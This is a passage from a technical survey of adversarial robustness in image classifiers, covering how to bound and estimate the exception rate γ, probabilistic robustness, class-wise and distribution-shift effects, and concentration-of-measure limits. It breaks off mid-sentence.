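Benchmarks rarely report γ. They usually report accuracy on unaltered images, which we can call A, and accuracy under attack. Accuracy and prediction-change risk together limit the true robust accuracy R, as explained earlier. Solving those limits for the risk, which is the smallest γ, gives

A − R ≤ smallest γ ≤ 1 − R.

The two ends differ by the ordinary error rate, 1 − A, because predictions that are wrong from the start may or may not be stable. However, attacks can miss failures, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on R. The share of images that a verifier proves correct throughout the ball is a lower bound on R. What a benchmark can actually establish about its test images is

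A − accuracy under attack ≤ smallest γ ≤ 1 − certified accuracy.

One minus accuracy under attack is not an upper bound on γ, although it is easy to mistake for one. The following CIFAR-10 results are all for ℓ∞ at 8/255:

| Network | Accuracy | Under attack | Certified | Smallest γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | – | at least 94.8% |
| Early adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | – | at least 43.1% |
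| Training for certificates, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% | 12.1% to 67.8% |
| SortNet, a Lipschitz network, 2022 | – | – | 40.39% | at most 59.6% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | – | at least 20.0% |

The 73.71% record still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first in June. But Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined all 98 adversarially trained models on this leaderboard and found none from after 2024, so newer and better networks may exist that nobody has submitted.

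The certified figure is even older. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) reported it for SortNet, along with 56.94% at the smaller radius of 2/255. SortNet was typically 3 to 6 points ahead of methods that compute bounds for more conventional networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes Lipschitz methods as the clear leaders at 8/255, but gives no newer record for them.

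For the 2024 network, AutoAttack changed a correct prediction to a wrong one on 1,997 of the 10,000 test images, which gives the lower bound of 20.0%. Some of the altered images no longer show the original object, but they still count towards γ. If the attacks missed nothing, γ would be at most 26.3%. Without certificates, we cannot rule out a much higher value.

By contrast, the 2020 network's robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points, but its range for γ spans more than 55. The network misclassifies 55.27% of the original images, and the benchmark does not record whether those wrong predictions are stable. Running the same attack and verifier with the predicted label in place of the true one would show whether they are. Until someone does this, the low figure of 12.1% is not evidence that this network is more stable than the one from 2024.

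By Bunzel's averages, the 98 models are 87.49% accurate normally and 53.44% accurate under attack, so the average lower bound on γ is about 34%. This is far better than the 94.8% of an ordinarily trained network, but the models are on average 7.59 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

### Random changes instead of the worst one

Probabilistic robustness drops the words "there exists". It draws x′ at random from the ball and allows the prediction to change in at most a share κ of the draws:

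Pr over x′ ( h(x′) ≠ h(x) ) ≤ κ.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, define it alongside the worst-case version and also require the label of x to be correct in both cases. They cite work that uses values of κ from 1% to 50%.

In many dimensions the two definitions can give opposite verdicts. Suppose that an input of 3,072 numbers has a flat decision boundary near it, at a distance of one tenth of the ℓ2 radius α. A random perturbation of length α crosses the boundary only if more than α/10 of it points that way. The part that points towards the boundary is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation α/√3,072, or α/55.4. It therefore has to exceed 5.54 standard deviations:

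1 − Φ(5.54) ≈ 1.5 × 10^(−8).

Only about 1.5 random perturbations in 100 million change the prediction (about 1.4 without the normal approximation). An attacker who can compute the gradient needs only one step, because the gradient points straight at the boundary. The input is therefore vulnerable under the worst-case definition but robust under probabilistic robustness at κ = 1%. In one dimension, it would be vulnerable under both definitions, because a random shift of at most α crosses a boundary at distance α/10 about 45% of the time.

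The boundary has to be much closer, 2.33 standard deviations or about 4.2% of α away, before 1% of random perturbations cross it. So for a flat boundary in this many dimensions, allowing the prediction to change for 1% of perturbations at radius α is like allowing no changes at radius 0.042α. Zhang and Sun prove a related result for classifiers that are optimal under the probabilistic definition. Every input on which such a classifier is probabilistically robust also has a smaller ball in which the prediction never changes.

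In 2022, Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed a way to train for probabilistic robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents it as a balance between average and worst-case performance. Zhang and colleagues explain that the method draws random perturbations of each training image and minimizes the average loss over a chosen share of them, taking those with the largest losses. If the share is 100%, this is ordinary training with random noise. As the share shrinks, the method comes closer to training on the worst case.

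PRBench compares this method with others. The results below are for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, with random changes drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball. The last three columns cover only images that the network classified correctly before any change.

| Training | Accuracy | Under the strongest attack | Random changes survived, radius 0.03 | Random changes survived, radius 0.12 | Images with κ ≤ 1%, radius 0.03 |
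|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 89.82% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 94.90% |
| Robey's method | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 92.56% |
| Projected gradient descent | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 98.01% |

The definitions give very different results for the ordinary network. Attacks succeed on every image, so its γ on the test set is at least 94.85%. But for about nine in ten of the images it classifies correctly, at most 1% of random changes cause an error.

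Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest there may be little practical need for special methods to improve it. But the last three columns leave out the images that adversarial training causes the network to misclassify. Multiplying those columns by accuracy gives the share of all images that a network gets right both before and after a random change. At radius 0.03, this is 92.6% for ordinary training, 93.3% for training with noise and 83.5% for adversarial training. At radius 0.12, the figures are 44.6%, 66.4% and 79.5%. Adversarial training therefore helps against large random changes, but against small ones its lower accuracy outweighs its gain in stability.

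Mu and Lim found a similar reversal with a measure that covers every test image. Their "tower robustness" is the probability that the classifier correctly labels a random point in the ball around a random input. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they could guarantee a tower robustness of more than 90.6% for a network trained by Robey's method, but only slightly above 80% for one trained with projected gradient descent.

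They propose this measure because they object to κ. Someone has to choose and justify its value, scores computed with different values of κ are hard to compare, and a developer can raise a score by allowing a larger κ. They also object that no finite sample can verify the condition with certainty, so a tester needs another parameter for the permitted chance of a wrong conclusion.

The need for sampling is a weaker objection than the difficulty of choosing κ, because testers can calculate how many draws they need. For κ = 1%, 299 draws without a changed prediction are enough to conclude, at the usual 5% significance level, that fewer than 1% of changes alter the prediction. The 100 draws that Robey and colleagues used are too few for this. Even if exactly 1% of changes altered the prediction, 100 draws would miss them all 37% of the time. A failed search for a worst case gives no such probability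 of having missed one, however long it runs.

Tower robustness removes κ from the definition but keeps the main weakness of random testing. Averaging over the ball hides rare failures, so the input near the flat boundary would score above 99.99999%.

The right definition depends on how the input is changed. If an attacker can study the classifier and choose the change, the worst case matters and the rarity of bad points offers little protection. The classifier with the secret key is a harder case. Its γ of 100% is the right measure of the danger if someone has the key, but if every copy is gone, the tiny chance of hitting the pattern at random is a better measure.

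Probabilistic robustness suits changes that nobody chooses, such as blur or failing equipment. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* tested a ResNet-18 that classifies images of bowel tissue with 90.68% accuracy. The model's probabilistic robustness was 66.03% for out-of-focus images and 40.20% for motion blur. Such changes can fall outside a small ℓ∞ ball, so a low γ in that ball might not have revealed the problem.

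A probabilistic score also depends on the distribution of the random changes. In PRBench at radius 0.08, the ordinary network withstood 76% of changes drawn from uniform noise but only 62% of those drawn from Gaussian noise. A tester therefore has to know roughly what changes the classifier will encounter. The worst-case definition does not require this, because if no point in the ball changes the prediction, no random change within the ball does either, whatever its distribution.

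## What the exception γ measures and what it hides

An input is vulnerable if its ball contains a point with a different prediction. For a given classifier and α, let V be the set of vulnerable inputs. The smallest valid γ is the probability of V under the distribution D. In the example with a threshold at 0 and α = 0.1, V contains the numbers above −0.1 and up to 0.1. γ limits the probability of V but doesn't restrict which inputs V contains.

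### A set that may have no probability

Probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, usually the Borel sets, which are built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proves that for every radius there is a Borel set whose expansion (all points within that radius of it) is not Borel. V can therefore fail to be Borel even if the classifier's decision regions are Borel.

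Pydi and Jog construct an example in three dimensions. They start with a Borel set in a square whose projection onto one side of the square is not Borel, which is possible, although this is far from obvious. They then lift the set onto a half-cylinder of radius α whose axis is parallel to that side. Each lifted point is exactly α from the nearest point on the axis and farther from all the others, so the axis points within α of the lifted set match the projection exactly. If h outputs 1 on the lifted set and 0 everywhere else, these are also the vulnerable points on the axis, so V is not Borel.

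Pydi and Jog repair this by allowing all universally measurable sets, to which every probability distribution on the Borel sets extends in exactly one way. They prove that the expansion of a Borel set is always universally measurable. Another repair uses the closed expansion, which is always Borel and also includes points whose distance to the set is α even if no point of the set is exactly that far away. It corresponds to the condition ρ(x) ≤ α on pointwise robustness, and Pydi and Jog show that it gives the same risk when the data have a density.

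*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) uses open balls, and any union of open balls is open and therefore measurable. It also shows that V can be non-measurable if the ball is replaced by an arbitrary set of permitted changes. For example, if the only inputs with a label-changing alternative are those in some non-measurable set, then V is that set.

None of this matters for digital images, because there are only finitely many of them and every subset has a probability. Pydi and Jog agree that applied work can probably ignore the issue, but they say it has led to incorrect proofs in theoretical work.

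### Estimating γ from a test set

Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs from D, checks each one exactly and finds k vulnerable. If p is the true probability of V, then k follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and p. The exact 95% upper limit on p is the value at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%. With no failures, this value satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

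For 10,000 inputs, the limits are:

| Vulnerable inputs found | 95% upper limit on the smallest γ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.047% |
| 10 | 0.17% |
| 100 | 1.18% |

A perfect result on 10,000 inputs therefore supports a γ of 0.03%, but not 0.001%, which would require about 300,000 inputs without a failure.

Exact checks are rarely possible for large networks. To get an upper limit, the tester must count every input without a certificate as a failure. If a verifier certifies 9,900 inputs and runs out of time on the other 100, the limit is 1.18%. Leaving out those 100 would give a limit of 0.03%, but the remaining 9,900 are not a fair sample, because inputs near a decision boundary are often the hardest to certify.

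The lower limit on the smallest γ counts only the failures that an attack has found. For the 2020 network trained for certificates, the smallest γ on the CIFAR-10 test images was between 12.1% and 67.8%. A 95% interval that also allows for sampling error is only slightly wider, from about 11.5% to 68.7%.

If ρ(x) is known exactly for each sampled input, the same sample can estimate the whole curve of γ against α. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a curve estimated from 10,000 inputs is within 1.4 percentage points of the true curve at all values of α simultaneously, with 95% confidence.

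### Why training inputs give too low a figure

The binomial calculation assumes that the classifier does not depend on the sampled inputs. Training inputs violate this assumption, because adversarial training adjusts the network to keep its predictions correct and stable around those inputs.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robustness measured on the training set can be misleading. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against projected gradient descent at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The error under attack on test images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% as training continued, even though it kept falling on the training images.

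Ordinary test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so it did not reveal the problem either. The lower bound on γ, which is error under attack minus ordinary error, rose from 29.3% to 38.0%.

Rice and colleagues recommend stopping training early, when the network performs best on a separate validation set. Their figure of 43.2% comes from the stopping point that did best on the test set itself, so it is probably slightly too low. A valid limit on γ requires choosing the network on one set of inputs and measuring γ on another.

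*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that this overfitting is more severe at larger radii and fairly mild at 2/255. More recent training methods reduce it but do not remove it. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo et al., 2026) compares eight methods on the same type of network by measuring the robust generalization gap, which is accuracy under attack on the training images minus the same accuracy on the test images.

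| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Smallest gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2.9 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 3.1 | 15.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 8.7 | 19.7 |

The paper's own method has the smallest gap in each row. For the method with the largest gap on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 57.9% on test images and about 68.2% on training images. These gaps include differences in ordinary accuracy, so they are not exactly gaps in γ.

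A network can even learn to be stable around images with meaningless labels. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), researchers shuffled the labels of training images they had classed as unlearnable, then trained a ResNet-18 adversarially. It reached nearly 100% accuracy under attack on those images, so its predictions there almost never changed. Its accuracy under attack on test images followed the same course as when the labels were correct. This suggests that the network had memorized a stable answer around each shuffled image and that these answers did not help it classify new images.

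Theory also suggests that the generalization gap is larger under attack. Pinot and colleagues describe a simplified problem with two classes, each normally distributed in d dimensions. A fixed number of training examples is enough to keep the gap small for any d when there is no attacker, but with an ℓ∞ attacker the number has to grow in proportion to √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

### When the attacker chooses the starting input

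In the definition, x is drawn at random and the attacker then chooses x′. This fits an attacker who wants to alter one particular photograph that someone else took. Many attackers can also choose x. A spammer, for example, can write a hundred messages, find one that gets past the filter after a small change, and send only that one.

If V has probability exactly γ, an attacker with n independent inputs from D has at least one vulnerable input with probability 1 − (1 − γ)^n.

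| Inputs available | γ = 1% | γ = 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

A γ of 1% gives little protection against an attacker who has 100 inputs and a way to test them. A test that finds no vulnerable inputs among 10,000 supports a γ of 0.03%, but that still allows a 95% chance that the next 10,000 inputs include a vulnerable one. Near-copies help the attacker less than independent inputs do, because they tend to be vulnerable or safe together.

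An attacker who can choose any input does not have to draw from D. If V contains even one point that the attacker can find and use, V's probability is irrelevant. As explained earlier, V is empty on real-valued inputs only if the classifier is constant.

### Failures that gather in one class

The overall γ is an average of the values for each class, weighted by how common the classes are:

γ = π₁γ₁ + π₂γ₂ + … + π_K γ_K,

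where π_k is the probability of class k and γ_k is the share of its inputs that are vulnerable. A small γ therefore allows γ_k to be as large as γ/π_k, up to 100%. With ten equally common classes and a γ of 1%, one class could have 10% vulnerable inputs. If only 1% of medical scans show a tumour, a classifier with a γ of 1% could be vulnerable on every one of them.

Experiments find large differences between classes, although they usually measure robust accuracy. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 whose average accuracy under attack was 52.12%. Its accuracy in the two weakest classes was 24.2% and 30.9%, so the other eight averaged about 58%. They warn that attackers can exploit the weak classes of a network that seems secure overall.

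They then changed the training labels. The original labels gave the correct class a target probability of 0.8, rather than 1, for every class. The new ones gave it 0.95 for hard classes and 0.65 for easy ones, with the rest spread over the wrong classes. Accuracy under attack rose to 30.2% and 39.1% in the two weakest classes, but the average barely moved, from 52.12% to 52.36%, so the averages alone would make the two networks look equally robust.

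The pattern appears in other networks too. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 17 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models from RobustBench. They scored each image by how far the probability of the correct label exceeded that of the most probable wrong label, and they use this score as a lower bound on the distance to a changed prediction. "Cat" had the lowest average score in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models, and "automobile" had the highest in 10 of the 17. They take this as a sign that the differences come more from the images than from the training method. They also cite earlier work in which robust accuracy varied by more than 30 percentage points between classes.

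They report that models with higher average scores tend to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes, and interpret this as a tension between robustness and fairness. The evidence for that interpretation is weaker, because they measure the gap as a difference between scores. If every class's score doubled, the gap would double too, even though the ratios between the scores would stay the same.

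Robust accuracy and these scores both penalize images that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation, so neither determines γ_k. Failures can also be concentrated in groups that the dataset doesn't label, such as photographs taken at night, and a class average can hide them just as an overall average can.

### When the inputs change

Bastani and colleagues assume that training and test inputs come from one distribution D, and define the frequency of failures relative to it. If a classifier receives inputs from a different distribution, the set V stays the same, but the probability that an input falls in V can change.

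In the threshold example with α = 0.1, 8.0% of inputs are vulnerable when the input distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Shrinking the standard deviation to 0.1 raises the figure to 68.3%. Keeping the standard deviation at 1 but moving the mean to 2 lowers the figure to 1.1%.

If the two distributions are close, the probability of V can increase only slightly in absolute terms. Their total variation distance t is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set, so the new probability of V is at most γ + t. The relative increase can still be large when γ is small. A shift of t = 1% could raise γ from 0.03% to 1.03%, more than 30 times as high.

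Even a change in how common the classes are can affect accuracy under attack. If the network of Zhao and colleagues received only images from its two weakest classes, in equal numbers, its accuracy under attack would be about 27.6%, compared with 52.12% on the balanced test set.

It is also easy to misjudge what D is. Mu and Lim remark that MNIST is a fair sample only of digits written by American employees and high school students. A γ measured on MNIST may not apply to a bank that reads cheques in another country.

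### The case for an average

An average over inputs lets testers compare classifiers on the same test set, and they can get a usable estimate of it from a sample of moderate size. However, no sample can show that V is empty.

The average also has a direct link to expected loss. Pinot and colleagues split the risk under attack into two parts:

risk under attack = ordinary risk + risk added by the attacker.

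The added risk equals accuracy minus robust accuracy, so by the limits given earlier it is at most γ. Suppose a service classifies a million inputs a day and an attacker alters all of them within the ball. If γ is 1%, the attacker causes on average at most 10,000 additional errors a day.

γ is the right quantity for a company whose errors all cost about the same and whose attackers cannot choose the original inputs. It is a poor guide to the largest harm one attacker can do. It also doesn't reflect how small the successful changes are, which adversarial severity measures.

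### Limits for every class

A stricter requirement is that γ_k be at most γ for every class. The overall exception rate then stays at most γ even if the class proportions change, as long as the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Testing this requires a class label for every test input.

Estimating γ separately for each class also requires more data. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. If exact checks of all 1,000 find no failures, the 95% upper limit on that class's failure rate is 0.30%. For all ten limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to rise to about 0.53%. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images include only 50 for each of its 1,000 classes. Even with no failures, the limit would be 5.8% for one class considered alone, and about 18% for each class if all 1,000 limits had to hold together.

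### Robustness everywhere, with an option to abstain

The global robustness of Leino and colleagues does not use a distribution. It requires that no two inputs within distance α of each other, anywhere in the input space, receive different ordinary labels. To make this possible, the classifier may output "not certified" instead of an ordinary label.

Their network decides when to abstain by using a limit K_i on how much the score for label i can change per unit of distance. If label j has the highest score s_j, the network gives that label only when

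s_j ≥ s_i + (K_i + K_j) × r for every other label i,

where r is the radius of the certificate. (Ties need a fixed rule.) This is the earlier margin test for Lipschitz networks, with a separate limit for each label. For example, let the two highest scores be 3 and 1, and let every K be 2. At r = 0.4 the second score could catch up only if it started at 1.4 or more, so the network answers. At r = 0.6 a start of 0.6 would be enough, so it abstains.

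Setting r to α/2 is enough for global robustness at α, by the midpoint argument given earlier. The robustness holds for every input, including those an attacker invents and those from a new distribution.

The guarantee is trivial if the network always abstains, so its usefulness still depends on an average over D, the share of inputs on which the network abstains. With r = α, this share is also a valid γ for the underlying classifier without the extra output, because the network abstains on every vulnerable input. But a user of the network learns which inputs are doubtful as they arrive, whereas γ gives only their frequency.

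This protection reduced accuracy in the 2021 experiments of Leino and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the underlying network classified 77.0% of test images correctly, but only 58.4% were both correctly classified and certified. The model therefore abstained on 18.6% of the images even though the network's answer was correct. On MNIST, these two accuracy figures were 99.0% and 95.7% at a radius of 0.3, and 97.0% and 62.8% at 1.58.

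An attacker can also exploit the option to abstain by making small changes that push inputs from a certified region into the strip between classes. If people have to review every uncertified input, the attacker could overload them without changing any ordinary label to another.

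## How small γ can be in high dimensions

A constant classifier has a γ of 0, and a useful classifier can too if the classes are far enough apart. But for some distributions, every classifier that uses two labels equally often has a large γ, even at radii that are tiny compared with the size of the inputs. This is due to concentration of measure, the tendency in many high-dimensional distributions for nearly all the probability to lie close to any set of substantial probability.

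### Close to any half of the inputs

Suppose an input consists of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers. Its ℓ2 length is almost always close to √3,072, or about 55, and two random inputs are usually about 78 apart. Yet 99.87% of inputs lie within distance 3 of a point whose coordinates have a negative sum. This distance depends only on the input's position along one direction, which has a standard deviation of 1, while the length of 55 comes from combining 3,072 such directions.

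The same figure is a minimum for every set with probability 1/2, however irregular its shape. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) expresses this with the concentration function, written T(b) here, which is the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set with probability at least 1/2. For normal inputs, T(b) = 1 − Φ(b), so T(3) is about 0.13% in any number of dimensions.

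### A bound for every classifier

The main tool is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set of normal inputs has probability Φ(a), then the set of all points within ℓ2 distance α of it has probability at least Φ(a + α). This bound is exact for a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use this inequality to bound prediction-change risk. For two labels with equal probability, the proof takes four steps:

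1. Let A be the set of inputs that h labels 0 and B the set that it labels 1. Each has probability 1/2, which is Φ(0).
2. The points within α of B have probability at least Φ(α). They consist of B itself and the vulnerable inputs in A, so the vulnerable inputs in A have probability at least Φ(α) − 1/2.
3. By the same argument with A and B exchanged, the vulnerable inputs in B also have probability at least Φ(α) − 1/2.
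4. No input is in both A and B, so the two probabilities add up:

smallest γ ≥ 2Φ(α) − 1.

At α = 3 this is 99.7%, although a change of length 3 is only about 5% of the length of a typical input in 3,072 dimensions. If the change is spread evenly across the dimensions, it moves each coordinate by 0.054.

A flat boundary through the origin attains the bound. If h outputs 1 when w·x is above 0, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖2, by the formula given earlier. Since w·x / ‖w‖2 has a standard normal distribution, the probability that an input is vulnerable is exactly 2Φ(α) − 1. The threshold on the number line is the one-dimensional case, so its table of γ lists the smallest values that any evenly balanced two-label classifier can reach for normal inputs in any dimension. The bound does not grow with the dimension, but typical inputs do, so a change of 3 is larger than almost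 every input in one dimension and small compared with a typical input in 3,072 dimensions.

γ can be much larger for boundaries that aren't flat. Fawzi and colleagues consider a checkerboard, which cuts every axis into intervals of length 1 and alternates the labels from cell to cell. In 100 dimensions with α = 0.05, γ is 4.0% for a flat boundary and above 99% for the checkerboard.

The bound also depends on how evenly a classifier uses its labels. At α = 1, it is 68.3% for two equally probable labels. The same argument gives 88.7% for ten equally probable labels, 9.2% for two labels if one has a probability of 1%, and 0 for a constant classifier.

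High dimension does not force γ to be large at every radius. The lower bound on γ also holds under ℓ∞, because an ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. The first-number classifier from the comparison of metrics, which has a γ of 2.5% at α = 8/255, attains the bound under both metrics. The bound is large only when α is comparable to the spread of the data along a single direction.

### Theorems for other distributions

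Several papers from 2018 prove similar limits without assuming normal inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, study points on spheres, and Diochnos and colleagues study random strings of bits. Mahloujifar and colleagues cover any distribution for which T(b) falls quickly. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allow each class to have its own distribution. The theorems bound different risks:

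| Theorem | Inputs | Distance | What it bounds | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues | outputs of a smooth function of normal numbers | any norm | prediction-change risk | no label has nearly all the probability |
| Gilmer and colleagues | uniform on a sphere | ℓ2 | average distance to the error region | some errors |
| Diochnos and colleagues | uniform strings of bits | Hamming | error-region risk | some errors |
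| Mahloujifar and colleagues | any concentrated distribution | the metric used for T(b) | error-region risk | an error rate above T(b) |
| Shafahi and colleagues | classes with bounded density on a sphere or cube | ℓ2 and others | corrupted-instance risk | a label that covers at most half the space |

The theorems that require some errors do not apply to a perfect classifier, because it has no error region, but the other two do.

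Mahloujifar and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose that h is wrong on a set E whose probability is greater than T(b). Then more than half of all inputs lie within b of E. If not, the inputs farther than b from E would form a set F with a probability of at least 1/2. By the definition of T, the points farther than b from F have a probability of at most T(b), so they can't include all of E. Some point of E would then lie within b of F, which contradicts the choice of F. Since more than half of all inputs are within b of an error, the inputs farther than b + b′ from every error have a probability of at most T(b′). They also adapt the proof to prediction-change risk.

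When inputs are made of independent parts, whatever the distribution of each part, even rare errors can be close to most inputs. For example, if a classifier takes 3,072 independent values and is wrong on 1% of inputs, then at least 99% of inputs can be turned into errors by changing 169 values or fewer. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that an algorithm can also find such errors in polynomial time, provided the original error rate is not negligible. This condition excludes the classifier with the secret key, whose errors are far too rare.

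For strings of bits, the errors that are hardest to reach form a Hamming ball, such as all the strings with the fewest ones. The number of ones in a random string of n bits has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. The 1% of strings with the fewest ones therefore have at least 1.16√n fewer than average, and an attacker can reach one of them from half of all strings with about that many flips. Diochnos and colleagues conclude from this that about 1.17√n flips are always enough to raise error-region risk from 1% to 50%, and twice as many to raise it to 99%. With 10,000 bits, 1.17√n is 117 flips, or about 1.2% of the string.

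A real classifier can be far from the limit given by the same theorem. For the rule that FIND-S learned for a 20-variable target, the theorem guarantees an error-region risk of only about 0.35% at ten flips, while the actual risk is 59%.

### Limits for the best classifier and results for trained ones

Gilmer and colleagues compared their bound with trained networks on the concentric spheres described earlier, of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. On the inner sphere, the theorem limits the average distance to the nearest error to roughly

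Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For an error rate of 1% this is about 0.10, whereas two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.4 apart.

"Adversarial Spheres" reports results for 60 networks of three designs, trained on different amounts of data and measured repeatedly during training. Whenever the error rate was high enough to estimate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate, so these networks could have become much more robust only by making fewer errors. A more accurate network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere.

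However, one of the designs, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data. Because the spheres are 0.3 apart, a classifier with its boundary halfway between them also has a γ of 0 at α = 0.14.

Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains about 1% of MNIST's handwritten digits and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a random image. An error rate of about 1% therefore does not by itself force errors to be closer than that. The errors of an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% were much closer, at an average distance of 1.3.

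Fawzi and colleagues reached a similar result with generated images. They assume that a function g turns normal numbers into an image and that moving those numbers by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t. For two equally probable labels, the bound becomes 2Φ(α/L) − 1. To apply it, they trained an image generator with 100 normal inputs and estimated how smooth it was. The table gives the ℓ2 change, as a percentage of the typical length of an image, within which a quarter of the predictions change:

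| Dataset and network | Largest value the theory allows | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 36% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary Wide ResNet | 10% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained Wide ResNet | 10% | 0.2% |

Even the adversarially trained network falls short of the limit by a factor of 50. A loose estimate of smoothness may explain part of this gap. When Fawzi and colleagues instead measured changes to the generator's 100 inputs, which requires no such estimate, the networks were within a factor of about 3 to 6 of the limit.

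They also use the theorem to argue that if only large changes can fool people, a smooth function of very many normally distributed numbers cannot accurately model natural images. If it did, small changes to those images would fool every classifier, including people.

### Classes that fill very little of the space

Whether any of these limits applies to photographs depends on how photographs are distributed. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues makes the issue easy to see because it contains the density of a class. Let U be the highest density of the class on the cube where every number lies between 0 and 1, relative to a uniform distribution. For a label that covers at most half the cube, the share of the class that is misclassified or vulnerable at ℓ2 radius α is at least

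1 − U × e^(−πα²) / (2πα).

(This includes a correction to the exponent by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.)

If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1 and the bound at α = 1 is 99.3%. Suppose instead that the class uses only half the range of each of the 3,072 numbers. Its density is 2^3,072, and the bound stays below 0 until α reaches about 26. Two random points in the cube are only about 23 apart, so the theorem provides no useful information about this class.

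Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this way out and call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "an ill-posed one". They also note that the theorem is weak for ℓ∞ attacks. It must be weak, because when data are spread uniformly over the cube, a classifier that checks only whether the first coordinate is above 1/2 has a γ of 6.3% for perturbations of up to 8/255.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) generalize the exception in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proving that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its probability in an exponentially small part of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localized, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

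The proof uses the fact that high-dimensional shapes lose volume quickly when they shrink. Suppose all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The points that are safe at radius α under a given label form the region for that label with a layer of thickness α removed. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the remainder has at most (1 − α)^n of the region's volume, which is less than e^(−nα). For 3,072 dimensions and α = 0.1, e^(−nα) is about 10^(−133). If most inputs of a class are safe, most of the class must fit into that remainder.

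Pal and colleagues add a separation condition to localization, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Each class k must have a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share η of the class may lie within 2α of the sets for other classes. Some classifier then has a corrupted-instance risk of at most δ + η at radius α. Roughly, it gives label k to everything within α of S_k. Prediction-change risk never exceeds corrupted-instance risk, so this classifier is also (α, δ + η)-robust.

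One of their examples is on a sphere, where the theorems about uniform inputs would suggest a large γ. Half of the data lie within distance 0.1 of a point P, and their density increases without limit towards P. The other half are spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and in high dimensions nearly all of them are about 1.57 from P, a quarter of the way around. A classifier with its boundary at distance 0.6 from P therefore has a γ of almost 0 at α = 0.4 in 500 dimensions, for example. γ is this small because half of the probability is concentrated in a tiny part of the sphere, far from nearly all of the other half.

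Pal and colleagues' result is consistent with the earlier theorems, whose assumptions exclude such distributions. It does not give a general method for finding the robust classifier. They also point out that a constant classifier can be robust without localization.

### The same images at several resolutions

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested both sides of this dispute on image datasets. MNIST and ImageNet differ in content as well as dimension, so instead of comparing them, the researchers took three collections of large images and reduced each to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the number of dimensions ranges from 12,288 to 480,000. VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains 17,411 artificial images, and the task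 is to identify which of ten generators made each one.

They first checked whether the classes are localized. For each class they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and computed

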